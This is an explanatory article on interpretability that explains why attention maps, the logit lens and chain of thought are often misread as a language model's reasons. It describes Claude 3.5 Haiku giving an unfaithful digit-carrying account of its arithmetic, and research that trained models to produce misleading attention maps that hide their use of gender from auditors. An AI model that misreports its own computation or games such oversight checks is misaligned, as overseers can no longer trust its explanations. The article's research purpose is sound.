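# How Parts of an AI Model Get Mistaken for Its Reasoning

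## What does it mean to read part of a model as its reasons?

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that studies how a trained model produces its outputs. This is hard for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because training produces billions of numbers with no labels. But some parts are easy to look at. A researcher can draw a heat map of the words a model weighted most, list the words that a middle layer points towards, find a neuron that responds to French text, or read the steps the model writes out before its answer. A component is any part of a model, or quantity it produces, that a person can inspect. A readout is the human-readable rendering of a component. People often treat a readout as the reason for the model's answer, which is sometimes a mistake.

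*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku problems such as 36 + 59 and traced which internal features contributed to the answer. Some features calculated the addition, while others worked like a lookup table, with an entry for adding something near 36 to something near 60. When asked how it had got the answer, the model wrote that it had added digit by digit and carried. The description seems plausible because this method is taught in school and gives the right answer, 95, but it leaves out the lookup table.

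A reader who accepts the description has taken five steps, probably without noticing. Each needs its own evidence.

1. Someone can inspect the component. This takes access and nothing else.
2. The readout looks meaningful. People can judge this by eye, but they are judging the readout and not yet the model.
3. The component encodes the information in question. The usual evidence comes from a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to recover a property from a model's internal state.
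4. The model uses the information at that place. To show this, a researcher has to change the component and see whether the output changes.
5. The information is the reason for the output. This takes an account of what the component does with the information, and of what else contributed.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) find much the same gaps in neuroscience, where researchers spent decades separating what information a brain region carries from what the rest of the brain does with it. They note that early probing studies of neural networks tempted researchers to infer that a network used information just because they could recover it.

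Researchers still sometimes read part of a model as its reasons. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers from mid-2024 to mid-2025 on chain of thought, the intermediate text a model writes before its answer. In 217 of them, including 14 of the 35 medical papers, the method or the safety argument depended on that text being a true account of the model's computation. A language model, GPT-4o, classified the papers from excerpts, so these counts are approximate.

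### One token through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and where a component sits in a transformer affects what we can learn from reading it. If the prompt is "36 + 59 =", the model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them all in parallel. We will follow the last token, "=".

A lookup table called the embedding turns the token into a vector $h_0$. This is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at the token's position that every layer takes as input and adds to. According to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), such vectors have hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

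Attention comes next, and it is the only operation that moves information between positions. A layer has several attention heads side by side. Each head computes a query $q$ from the vector at "=", and a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$ from the vector at every position $j$ up to that point. It then calculates

$$A_j = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right),$$

where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. These are the attention weights. The head adds $W_O \sum_j A_j v_j$ to the residual stream, so the position of "=" can now hold information about 36 and 59. Elhage and colleagues stress that the weights settle only where information comes from. Other matrices settle what information moves, and an attention map leaves those out.

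Then the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2.$$

The function $\sigma$ acts on each number separately, and each result is the activation of one neuron. A typical MLP layer has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. The layer's output is also added to the stream.

The layers repeat this dozens of times. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the result after $L$ layers as one long sum, leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation:

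$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left(\mathrm{Attn}_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell\right).$$

Layers add to the residual stream rather than replace it, so information can reach the output by a path that skips a given component. Such a path is called a bypass. The shortest one runs from the embedding to the output without passing through any layer, and it helps the model predict common pairs, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The opposite of a bypass is a bottleneck, a component through which all the relevant information must pass. The final vector at the last position is a bottleneck for the next token because the model computes its prediction from that vector alone.

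That vector goes to the unembedding, a matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, a sampling procedure picks one token, say "95", and the model runs again on the lengthened text. The new token enters through the embedding like any other. A chain of thought can affect an answer through this loop, because the model takes its own words back in as input. But attention also draws on the internal vectors at all the earlier positions, so the choice of words is not the only link between one step and the next.

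| Component | Where it sits | Usual readout |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | Inside each attention head | A heat map over the input words |
| A layer's state | The residual stream after that layer | A ranked list of words, from applying the unembedding early |
| A neuron | One number inside an MLP, just after $\sigma$ | The texts that activate it most |
| Chain of thought | Outside the layers, in the sampled tokens | The text itself |

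### Why a neuron can mean something and a coordinate of the stream need not

A neuron is a single number, and so is each coordinate of the residual stream, yet researchers seldom ask what the stream's 412th coordinate means. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (Elhage et al., 2021) gives the reason. If we rotate the whole stream by any rotation $R$, and rotate every matrix that takes input from it or adds to it to match, the rotations cancel. The coordinates change but the model computes the same function, so the architecture gives us no reason to expect any single coordinate to be meaningful.

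The trick fails inside the MLP because $\sigma$ treats each axis separately. ReLU, a common choice of $\sigma$, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the vector is first rotated by 45 degrees to (1.41, 0), ReLU leaves it unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. The result therefore depends on the axes along which ReLU is applied. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a set of axes that the architecture singles out in this way a privileged basis. They describe it as a minimal condition for asking what a neuron means. A privileged basis encourages features to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will. Superposition, the storage of more concepts than there are dimensions as overlapping directions, works against this alignment.

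Real models do not fully match the theory. Tim Dettmers had reported that a few residual stream coordinates in large transformers hold values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found the same thing in a model of 200 million parameters, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 such outliers among 1,280 dimensions. When they randomly rotated the matrices of a version with simplified normalisation, its performance barely changed. Models trained with random rotations built in also learned as well as the original, so a transformer does not need these special coordinates. The researchers suspected Adam, a standard training algorithm that rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate, but did not conclude that it was the cause. A LessWrong post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports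 their suspicion with a model of 12 million parameters, in which the effect disappeared when plain stochastic gradient descent replaced Adam.

When a residual stream has a huge value in one coordinate, the optimizer seems to be the reason it falls on a single coordinate. Such a value is about the most noticeable thing in the stream, so people may ask which concept that coordinate represents.

### Faithful and plausible, encoded and used

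Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities of an explanation that researchers often confuse. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. The story about carrying digits is plausible but unfaithful, while a printout of every multiplication behind "95" would be faithful but wouldn't help anyone understand the answer. Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), in *Is Attention Explanation?*, similarly argue that if explanations did not have to be understandable, the most faithful explanation of a model would be the model itself.

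Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that misrepresents how the model decided. They also show why users can't settle whether an explanation is accurate. A system could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it because the nicer-looking highlights would point them to the correct answers, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model decided.

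The same paper calls strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". Any explanation shorter than the computation leaves something out, so it will be inaccurate for some input. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want faithfulness measured by degree, for particular models and tasks or for particular regions of the input space. That seems right, and it is a problem for critics as well as enthusiasts, since one counterexample shows only that a method is not always faithful.

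The second pair of terms, encoding and use, concerns the inside of the model. A component encodes information if someone can recover the information from it. The model uses the information in that component if its output depends on the information there. In *Use and usability* (2026), a review across neuroscience, philosophy and computer science, Baker, Lange and colleagues give the example of a rat looking for food in a maze. The rat's brain may carry detailed information about the texture of the walls, even if that information makes no difference to finding the food. They add that the format of the information matters too. The signal leaving the retina contains the identity of the object in view, but the signal needs much more processing before a simple decoder could extract that identity.

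A language model can encode information many layers before it uses it. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) tested where a model holds its estimate of a conversation partner's expertise. A probe recovered the estimate best at layer 8, but interventions had no effect there and began to work only near layer 36. The experiment covered one model and 28 base conversations, so the layer numbers may not apply to other models. A component can also affect the output when probes find little in it, so a failed probe is weak evidence that the component does nothing. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of image models that count objects, altering certain middle-layer tokens changed the predicted count even though probes recovered little about the count from them.

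### Changing a component to see what happens

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, divide interpretability methods into those that observe a network and those that alter it. Two common ways to alter a network are ablation and patching. Ablation removes a component or sets it to zero. For example, a researcher might set one neuron to zero while the model works on 36 + 59 and check whether it still answers 95. Patching replaces a component's value with its value from another input, or with a chosen value. For example, a researcher might run the model on 36 + 12, copy one attention head's output into the run on 36 + 59, and check whether the answer moves towards 48.

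*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of refusal, when a model declines to answer a harmful request, to explain what a researcher may conclude from such results. If a layer's state predicts refusal, the researcher can conclude only that refusal can be decoded from that layer. If overwriting the layer's state changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can conclude that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions of the test. Even then, the layer may not be the refusal mechanism, and the effect may disappear with a new kind of attack.

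Explaining one particular answer requires still more evidence, because it means claiming what the model would have done on the same prompt if the layer's state had been different. Joshi and colleagues consider such claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This may be slightly too pessimistic, since a researcher can rerun the same prompt through the same network with one value changed, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. But it is hard to know that the changed value represents the concept and nothing else.

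A clear effect on the model's output also doesn't show what the component was doing. Hu and colleagues distinguish a component's causal relevance from its causal role. Zeroing a neuron might make the model get 36 + 59 wrong because the neuron held the sum, because it passed along one of the digits, or because later layers malfunction whenever that neuron is set to zero.

### In what sense a model has reasons

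In everyday speech, reasons belong to agents. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research on explanation, notes that people ask for someone's reasons for choosing a book but only for the causes of a fall. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) lists three kinds of reasons that philosophers distinguish: normative reasons, which count in favour of an action; motivating reasons, which someone acts on; and explanatory reasons, which explain why the action happened.

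We need only explanatory reasons to ask whether a readout is the reason for an output. A model's reasons, in this modest sense, are the factors and intermediate steps that produced the output. For 36 + 59, these include the lookup-table features, whether or not the model believes anything about arithmetic. Even this sense excludes explanations that only fit the output. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) borrows the philosopher Donald Davidson's distinction between a reason that merely rationalises an action and the reason for which someone acts, which must causally explain it. The story about carrying digits makes sense of the answer 95, but that doesn't show that the model produced it by carrying digits.

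Some authors require more than a causal contribution. The same 2026 paper reserves the word "agency" for behaviour driven by an objective that belongs to the system itself, and its authors know of no experiment on deceptive behaviour that has established such an objective. Harding (2023) counts an internal pattern as a representation only if the system uses the pattern's information for the task and the pattern can misrepresent. *Representation in large language models* (2025) replies that a general account should not tie representation to particular tasks or include misrepresentation among its criteria.

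In their paper on chain of thought, Barez and colleagues set four conditions for written reasoning. Changing a step should be able to change the conclusion, the conclusion should depend on the steps, the text should disclose every critical cause, and the reasoning should be sound. They relax the last condition, since a model can reason badly and report it accurately. The explanation of 36 + 59 most clearly fails the third condition, disclosure. No single ablation can check for full disclosure, because showing that one component matters does not show how much of the answer came from elsewhere.

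## Does an attention map show why a model gave its answer?

An attention map shades each word of the input by the weight an attention head gave it, or by the average weight across several heads. If a model labels a film review negative and the darkest word is "waste", most people will conclude that "waste" is the reason for the label.

The head's output at one position is

$$y = \sum_j A_j\, f(x_j).$$

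Here $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, $A_j$ is the attention weight on it, and $f$ is the transformation by the head's value and output matrices. The weights are positive and sum to one, so they look like shares of the decision, perhaps 60% for "waste" and 5% for "movie". The model already computes them for every prediction, so the explanation needs no extra computation. In 2016 Li and colleagues called attention "an important way to explain the workings of neural models". *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) quotes this as the common view of the time.

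But the weights in the formula set how much each vector counts in a sum, which is different from how much it affects the model's decision. Researchers spent much of 2019 arguing over whether this difference matters in practice.

### The dispute of 2019

Most of the models in the dispute were BiLSTMs rather than transformers. A BiLSTM is an older kind of network that processes a text word by word in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a classifier computes the answer from that average. This should be a favourable case for attention maps, because there is only one set of attention weights and the classifier receives only the average.

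Jain and Wallace trained such models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news articles, hospital records and reading comprehension questions. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, words with high weights should also score highly on other measures of importance. They compared the weights with gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in a word's input, and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when the word is deleted. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The average agreement between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 on newsgroup posts to 0.47 on hospital records, and between attention and leave-one-out scores from 0.05 to 0.44.

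These numbers may be a little too low, because a long text has many irrelevant words and their arbitrary order adds noise to any ranking. But the same noise would affect the gradient and leave-one-out rankings, and those agreed with each other more than either agreed with attention, by an average of more than 0.2.

Jain and Wallace also changed the weights while leaving the rest of the model alone. For one negative review, the trained model gave "waste" a high weight and put the probability of a positive review at 0.01. They then searched for weights as different as possible that would leave the prediction nearly unchanged, and found a set that favoured "was" and still gave 0.01. Even randomly shuffling the original weights changed the prediction by a median of only 0.006. They found many such cases in every dataset. The clearest exception was the records of patients with diabetes, where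 shuffling did change the prediction, probably because a few words are almost enough to determine the diagnosis.

In a concurrent paper, *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set attention weights to zero and rescaled the rest. Their test was easier to pass because they checked only whether the weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, regardless of how earlier layers had changed the words. Their models sorted Yahoo questions by topic and predicted the ratings of film, product and business reviews. Zeroing the highest weight usually changed the output more than zeroing a random one, which counts in favour of attention. But in the models that attend to whole sentences, zeroing the highest weight left the decision unchanged for at least 84% of the documents in every dataset.

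If erasing the largest attention weight doesn't change a model's decision, that could just mean that several sentences in the document point to the same answer. So Serrano and Smith kept erasing weights from the top of the ranking until the decision flipped, and compared ranking by attention with other rankings. Ranking by gradients often flipped the decision with fewer erasures. In every model whose encoder combined information from several words, the documents where gradients needed fewer erasures outnumbered those where attention did by at least 1.6 to 1. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance, which seems a fair summary of both papers.

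In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace. They found the correlation tests convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights. They argued that an attention layer learns together with the rest of the network, so researchers cannot treat its weights as a separate part to swap out. No trained model had produced the weights that favoured "was", and the search had found a new set for each text separately. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, which the model reduces to one number, so it would be surprising if no other weighting gave the same number. They added that people use attention as one possible explanation, so finding a second does not make the first false.

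Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that Jain and Wallace's experiments lacked baselines. When they forced a model to weight all words equally, its F1 score (where 1 is perfect) hardly fell on the two news datasets, from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. The model did not need attention for those tasks, so changing the weights could not reveal much. In their words, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On the diabetes records, equal weights did hurt, lowering the score from 0.775 to 0.706. Wiegreffe and Pinter also retrained the same model from eight random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied so much between runs that Jain and Wallace's extreme alternative weights looked less remarkable.

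They then trained complete models to imitate the original's predictions while keeping their attention weights as different from the original's as possible. This worked. On IMDb reviews one such adversary scored 0.905, against 0.902 for the normal model, with very different weights. To find out whether its weights were as good as the original's, they built a simple classifier that handles each word in isolation and gave it weights from elsewhere. These are its F1 scores:

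| Dataset | Equal weights | Weights it learned itself | Weights from the normal BiLSTM | Weights from the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes records | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia records | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Stanford sentiment | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDb reviews | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The normal weights helped the simple classifier on every dataset, so they contain information about which words matter for the task. The adversary's weights were much worse on three of the four datasets. But these results are not evidence that the BiLSTM used the weights to pick out those words, and the adversary reached the same predictions without doing so.

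Wiegreffe and Pinter are right that weights found by a search are not a competing explanation of what the model did. A separately trained adversary doesn't provide one either, since two models can reach the same answer in different ways. The shuffling result is harder to dismiss. An intervention that changes a network's output may simply have damaged the network, but here the output barely changed. In those cases the model would have given the same answer wherever the weight had gone, so the weight on "waste" cannot have decided it. The word itself may still have been decisive if the BiLSTM had already copied its meaning into the vectors at other positions.

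*Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) reports that Vashishth and colleagues later ran tests across a range of language tasks and found that attention weights do correlate with feature importance. Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of model. When Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with an encoder that handles each word separately, the agreement between attention weights and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84.

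### Training a model to hide what it uses

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained the original model itself to produce misleading weights, which nobody had done in the work described so far. De-Arteaga and colleagues had used the attention on words such as "she" and "he" to check for gender bias in models that predict occupations, and Pruthi's team worried that a company might train its model to pass such a check.

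One of their tasks was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies. They removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data, so that gender became a useful clue. Then they added a penalty to the training objective,

$$-\lambda \log\Bigl(1 - \sum_{j \in I} A_j\Bigr),$$

where $I$ is the set of gendered words. The penalty grows as more attention goes to those words, and $\lambda$ controls its strength.

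With no penalty, the BiLSTM put 50.3% of its attention on gendered words and classified 96.4% of the biographies correctly. With the penalty, that attention fell below 0.1% and accuracy did not change. A model trained without access to the gendered words reached only 93.3%, so the penalised model must have been using them. The method also worked on BERT, an early transformer with 144 attention heads, even when the researchers penalised only the head that gave gendered words the most weight. On a sentiment task with distracting sentences, the method failed for the two smaller models, which lost much of their accuracy. Only BERT stayed accurate while keeping its attention low.

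Pruthi and colleagues investigated how the information got through. They trained a BiLSTM to identify a person's gender from a biography, then set its attention on pronouns to exactly zero. It still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly, because the recurrent layers had already passed the information to neighbouring words. A simpler model without those layers dropped to about 50%, which is chance. In that model, the vectors for gendered words had grown much longer during training, so a tiny attention weight multiplied by a long vector had still affected the output until the weight was set to zero.

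Three graduate students then judged 50 predictions with each kind of attention map. They thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions shown with ordinary maps and 0% of those shown with manipulated maps, although both models used gender. They rated the manipulated maps nearly as trustworthy as the ordinary ones, at 2.67 against 3.00 on a four-point scale. Three people is a very small sample, but they agreed almost perfectly, and nothing in the maps could have alerted them to the manipulation.

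Low attention on a word is poor evidence that a model ignores the word, at least when the developer has a motive to hide that the model uses it. This doesn't mean that ordinary training produces deceptive maps, but the two workarounds, long vectors and leakage between positions, also occur in models that nobody trained to hide anything.

### What the weights leave out

A weight tells us what fraction of a vector enters the sum, but not how long the vector is. Suppose a head attends to three tokens:

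| Token | Attention weight | Length of value vector | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Second | 0.2 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Third | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |

An attention map would highlight the first token, which contributes least. The second token contributes almost six times as much and would look faint.

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring the length of $A_j f(x_j)$ instead of $A_j$ alone, and tested this on BERT with 992 Wikipedia passages. The correction made a large difference for some tokens, including very common words, which tended to have short value vectors. A word's rarity correlated 0.75 with the length of its value vector but only 0.06 with its attention weight. So BERT plays down uninformative words such as "the" through the length of their value vectors, which an attention map leaves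 out.

The correction is limited because two long contributions can point in opposite directions and cancel, and a long contribution may lie in a direction that later layers don't use. It describes what went into the head's output better than the attention map does, but it doesn't show how that output affected the model's answer.

The largest discrepancies involve attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of weight but contribute very little. They arise because the softmax makes a head's weights sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to collect from a text still has to put its weight somewhere. In BERT, much of it goes to the separator, a token that marks the end of a passage and has no meaning of its own. Clark and colleagues suggested in 2019 that attention to the separator works as a "no-op", or an instruction to do nothing, and noticed that changing the size of these weights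 barely affected BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that this is because the heads that give the separator the most weight tend to give it the shortest vectors, with a correlation of −0.69, so the product of the two stays small. Full stops and commas follow the same pattern more weakly.

Attention sinks mislead anyone who assumes the darkest spot on an attention map matters most. When a head puts 90% of its weight on a full stop, that head most likely has almost no effect on the output.

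### When a position no longer stands for its word

An attention map shades words, but the attention head works on vectors. In a transformer's first layer, the vector at "waste" represents that word and its place in the text. In later layers, it may also contain information from the rest of the sentence, and information about "waste" may have moved to other positions. A heavy weight on that position therefore doesn't show which word mattered.

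Serrano and Smith tested this by varying how far information could spread before it reached the attention layer. One version used a recurrent encoder, which could carry information across the whole text. In a second, each word's vector could take in only two neighbours on either side, and a third had no encoder, so each vector represented only its own word. With the recurrent encoder, the researchers often had to erase a very large share of the vectors before the decision flipped. They had to erase fewer with the narrower encoder, and far fewer with no encoder. Without an encoder, attention also ranked importance about as well as gradients did, or better. This is the best evidence in the dispute about why attention maps fail, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the failure largely went away.

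Each layer of a transformer mixes information between positions, but less than its attention maps suggest. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) estimated how much of a position's new vector comes from other positions in each attention block of BERT. The estimate was 97% based on attention weights alone, 85% when they included the lengths of the vectors, and 19% when they also included the residual stream and layer normalisation.

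The residual stream explains most of that drop. Attention adds its output to an existing vector that is usually much longer. Most of what a position holds after a layer has therefore bypassed that layer's attention, as described in the previous section. A map of the weights leaves this bypass out, so it makes attention look like the whole computation when it may be a small adjustment. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that this is why other researchers could discard BERT's learned attention patterns without doing much harm.

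The 19% figure weakens the point about mixing, but mixing still adds up across layers. If a position took a fifth of its vector from elsewhere in each of twelve layers, only about 7% of the original would remain. This calculation is rough, because a vector's length doesn't measure information. Brunner and colleagues, whose work the paper cites, found that the original word could often be recovered from the vector at its position, especially in the lower layers. Attention maps from the lowest layers are therefore safer to read word by word, although those layers are also the furthest from the answer.

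### Why one score per word is not enough

Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) argue in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that even if someone corrected the weights for all of this and got one accurate number for each word, those numbers would not describe how a transformer behaves. Many explanation methods, including ones that don't use attention, give each word a score and imply that the scores add up to the output. The paper proves that a transformer can't work that way, except in trivial cases.

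The proof compares the texts "perfect", "perfect perfect" and "perfect perfect perfect". If each "perfect" added 1.5 to the output, the outputs would be 1.5, 3 and 4.5. But attention weights sum to one, so a head returns an average of the value vectors, and the average of identical vectors is the same however many there are. The rest of the model therefore receives the same input for all three texts and produces the same output, no matter how many layers it has.

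This version of the proof leaves out the information about word order that real transformers add to their inputs, which could in principle let a model count the repetitions. So Leemann and colleagues also trained ordinary BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 models on artificial data that followed an additive rule, in which word scores are summed. The models' outputs stayed almost constant however many times "perfect" was repeated. Simple networks without attention learned the rule well.

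As a replacement they propose SLALOM, which describes each word by two numbers. A word's value $v$ is the output it would produce alone, and its importance $s$ determines how much it counts against the other words present:

$$F = \sum_i a_i\, v(t_i), \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}}.$$

$F$ is the model's log odds for a positive label. Suppose "the" has a value of 0.5 and an importance of −2, and "great" has a value of 2 and an importance of 1. The output for "the" alone is 0.5. In "the great", "the" gets only about 5% of the weight, and the output is 1.93. No single score for "the" could describe both cases. Leemann and colleagues found this pattern in a real film review, where "the" was mildly positive by itself but had so little importance that other words outweighed it.

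When up to ten random words were deleted from a sentence, SLALOM predicted the change in the model's output with as much as 70% less error than the next best method. On a standard benchmark that deletes words in order of their supposed importance, SHAP, a well-known method that gives each word one score, did equally well. Researchers fit SLALOM to a model's outputs from the outside, so its importance scores are not the attention weights of any actual head. It describes how the model responds to its input, not how it computes that response. Still, like the value-vector correction, SLALOM separates how much a word counts from what it contributes when it does, though it uses a completely different method.

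### Later tests on larger and newer models

*Order in the Court* (2021) repeats Bastings and Filippova's question of why we should worry about whether attention is faithful when other methods already measure how much each input matters. One reason is that attention weights need no extra computation, while those methods usually run the model many times on altered inputs.

In *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025) tested whether cross-attention weights, which take little compute to obtain, show which parts of the audio affect a model's output. In these models, an encoder processes the audio and a decoder writes the transcript or translation, using cross-attention to draw on the encoder's output. Engineers routinely use the weights to work out when each word was spoken. The researchers blanked out parts of the audio given to three models,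 with 125 million to 878 million parameters, and measured how much each part affected each output word. Cross-attention captured only about half of this effect.

They then repeated the measurement on the encoder's output, where mixing inside the encoder can no longer blur the result. Agreement improved, but only to between 52% and 75% at best. Mixing therefore explains part of the gap, but much of it remains even when each weight is compared with the vector it multiplies. The percentages come from correlations between two maps, so they are not shares of the model's computation.

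Two papers from 2026 looked for a link between attention and behaviour in language models and did not find one. *Semantic Gravity Wells* studied models that had been told not to use a particular word and sometimes used it anyway. The forbidden word received about the same share of attention when the models failed (1.1%) as when they succeeded (1.2%), and "Do not" received 0.6% in both cases. These figures are averages over all attention heads, so they could hide one or two heads that made the difference.

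*Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five kinds of message inserted into a model's context. The kind that received the most attention had no effect on behaviour. Only one kind changed behaviour, and another that received slightly more attention did not. The comparison covers only 36 matched cases and a single layer, so it would be weak evidence for a general rule, but it is a good counterexample to the assumption that a message with more attention has more influence.

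### What an attention map does show

The attention formula guarantees that a head takes nothing from a position if its weight there is zero, and almost nothing if the weight is tiny and the value vector is of ordinary length. In models such as GPT-2, the weight on every later position is exactly zero by design. An attention map therefore reliably shows where a head can move information from. *Semantic Gravity Wells* similarly describes the weights as a "routing" signal.

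For some heads, knowing which tokens they attend to is most of what we want. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey, describes heads in BERT that link verbs to their direct objects or nouns to their determiners, matching these grammatical relations with over 75% accuracy. It also describes induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If a text contains "36 + 59 = 95" and later "36 + 59 =", an induction head at the second "=" attends to the token that followed the first "=" and copies it. The attention map shows that the head attends to "95", but confirming that it copies "95" requires examining the value and output matrices, which determine what the head moves.

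These findings describe what a head generally does across thousands of texts, and they are more reliable than claims about one answer. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that the syntactic patterns have led some researchers to recommend attention for explaining a model as a whole. But a head that reliably links verbs to their objects may have had no influence on whether the model classified this particular review as negative.

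Knowing where a model gets its information is also useful in translation, because words in the source text usually correspond to words in the output. Kobayashi and colleagues used attention to extract these word pairs from a German-to-English transformer. When they used the usual method, matching each source word to the English word the model was about to produce, the error rate was 47.7% in the best layer. But heads in the early layers attended to the source of the word the model had just received as input. Shifting the match by one word cut the error rate to 29.8%, and correcting for the length of the value vectors cut it to 25.0%, lower than the 28.4% scored by fast_align, a program written for this purpose.

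Most researchers who study attention heads now treat the map as a starting point. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) review the shift from looking at heads to altering them, and recommend using maps to suggest hypotheses and interventions to test them. The results of these tests can be hard to interpret. When Michel and colleagues removed BERT's 144 heads one at a time, removing most of the heads made little difference, but if two heads do the same job, each will look useless when removed alone because the other still does it. Jain and Wallace hoped instead for models that must first select a few words and then compute their answer from those alone.

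## Does the logit lens show what a model is thinking at each layer?

Unlike an attention map, which covers one operation inside a layer, the logit lens covers the whole residual stream after a layer and produces a ranked list of words. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the method in a blog post, *interpreting GPT* (2020).

A model normally applies its unembedding only to the final vector. The logit lens applies the same matrix early, to the vector $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$:

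$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\bigr).$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding and norm is the model's final layer normalisation. The final vector is $h_\ell$ plus everything the later layers add. The lens leaves those additions out, so it gives the prediction the model would make if the later layers added nothing.

On GPT-2, the early layers gave nonsense or a word of roughly the right type, the middle layers often gave a good guess, and the later layers refined it. After "GPT-3, an aut", for example, the lens gave "oreceptor" before it settled on "oregressive". nostalgebraist described the readout as what GPT "believes" after each step of processing, but warned that the model's activations probably hold other information that scores over tokens can't show. In one of the post's examples, GPT-2 had to repeat the rare word "plasma" from earlier in the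 text, and the lens ranked it low until the very last layers. The model must have kept the word somewhere in order to copy it, so the readout can leave out a word that the model has stored.

### A middle layer with different coordinates

The formula implicitly assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates as the final layer. Suppose a model has a two-dimensional residual stream and a two-word vocabulary. The unembedding's row for "cat" is (1, 0) and its row for "dog" is (0, 1). After a middle layer, the state is (1, 0), and the later layers rotate it by 90 degrees to (0, 1).

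| | State | Score for "cat" | Score for "dog" | Top word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens at the middle layer | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | "cat" |
| The model's output | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | "dog" |

Ignoring normalisation, the lens gives "cat" a probability of 73%, and the model then gives "dog" 73%. These results don't establish that the model first thought of a cat and then changed its mind. If the later layers apply this rotation to every input, then (1, 0) is how the middle layer stores "dog", and "cat" was never involved. If they apply it only on certain prompts, the state may have stood for "cat", and the later layers used it to produce "dog". The logit lens gives the same result in both cases because the state and the unembedding are the same. To distinguish the cases, we would have to know what the later layers do with such a state on other inputs.

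nostalgebraist noticed that a model could compute exactly what GPT-2 computes while rotating the vector at every layer, and that the lens would then produce nonsense. The post suggests that this doesn't happen in GPT-2 because each layer adds to the existing vector, which makes it easy for a layer to leave most of that vector alone. This is a tendency and not a guarantee, and it soon failed on other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that on GPT-Neo-2.7B, a model from 2021, the logit lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top word was often just the input token in more than half the layers.

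They also found that the lens gives too much probability to some words, whatever the text. They averaged the lens's predictions and the model's own predictions over many texts, and the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. By the same measure, the final predictions of a small and a large Pythia model differ by 0.0068 bits. So when a word becomes more or less likely from one layer to the next, some of the change may come from the lens.

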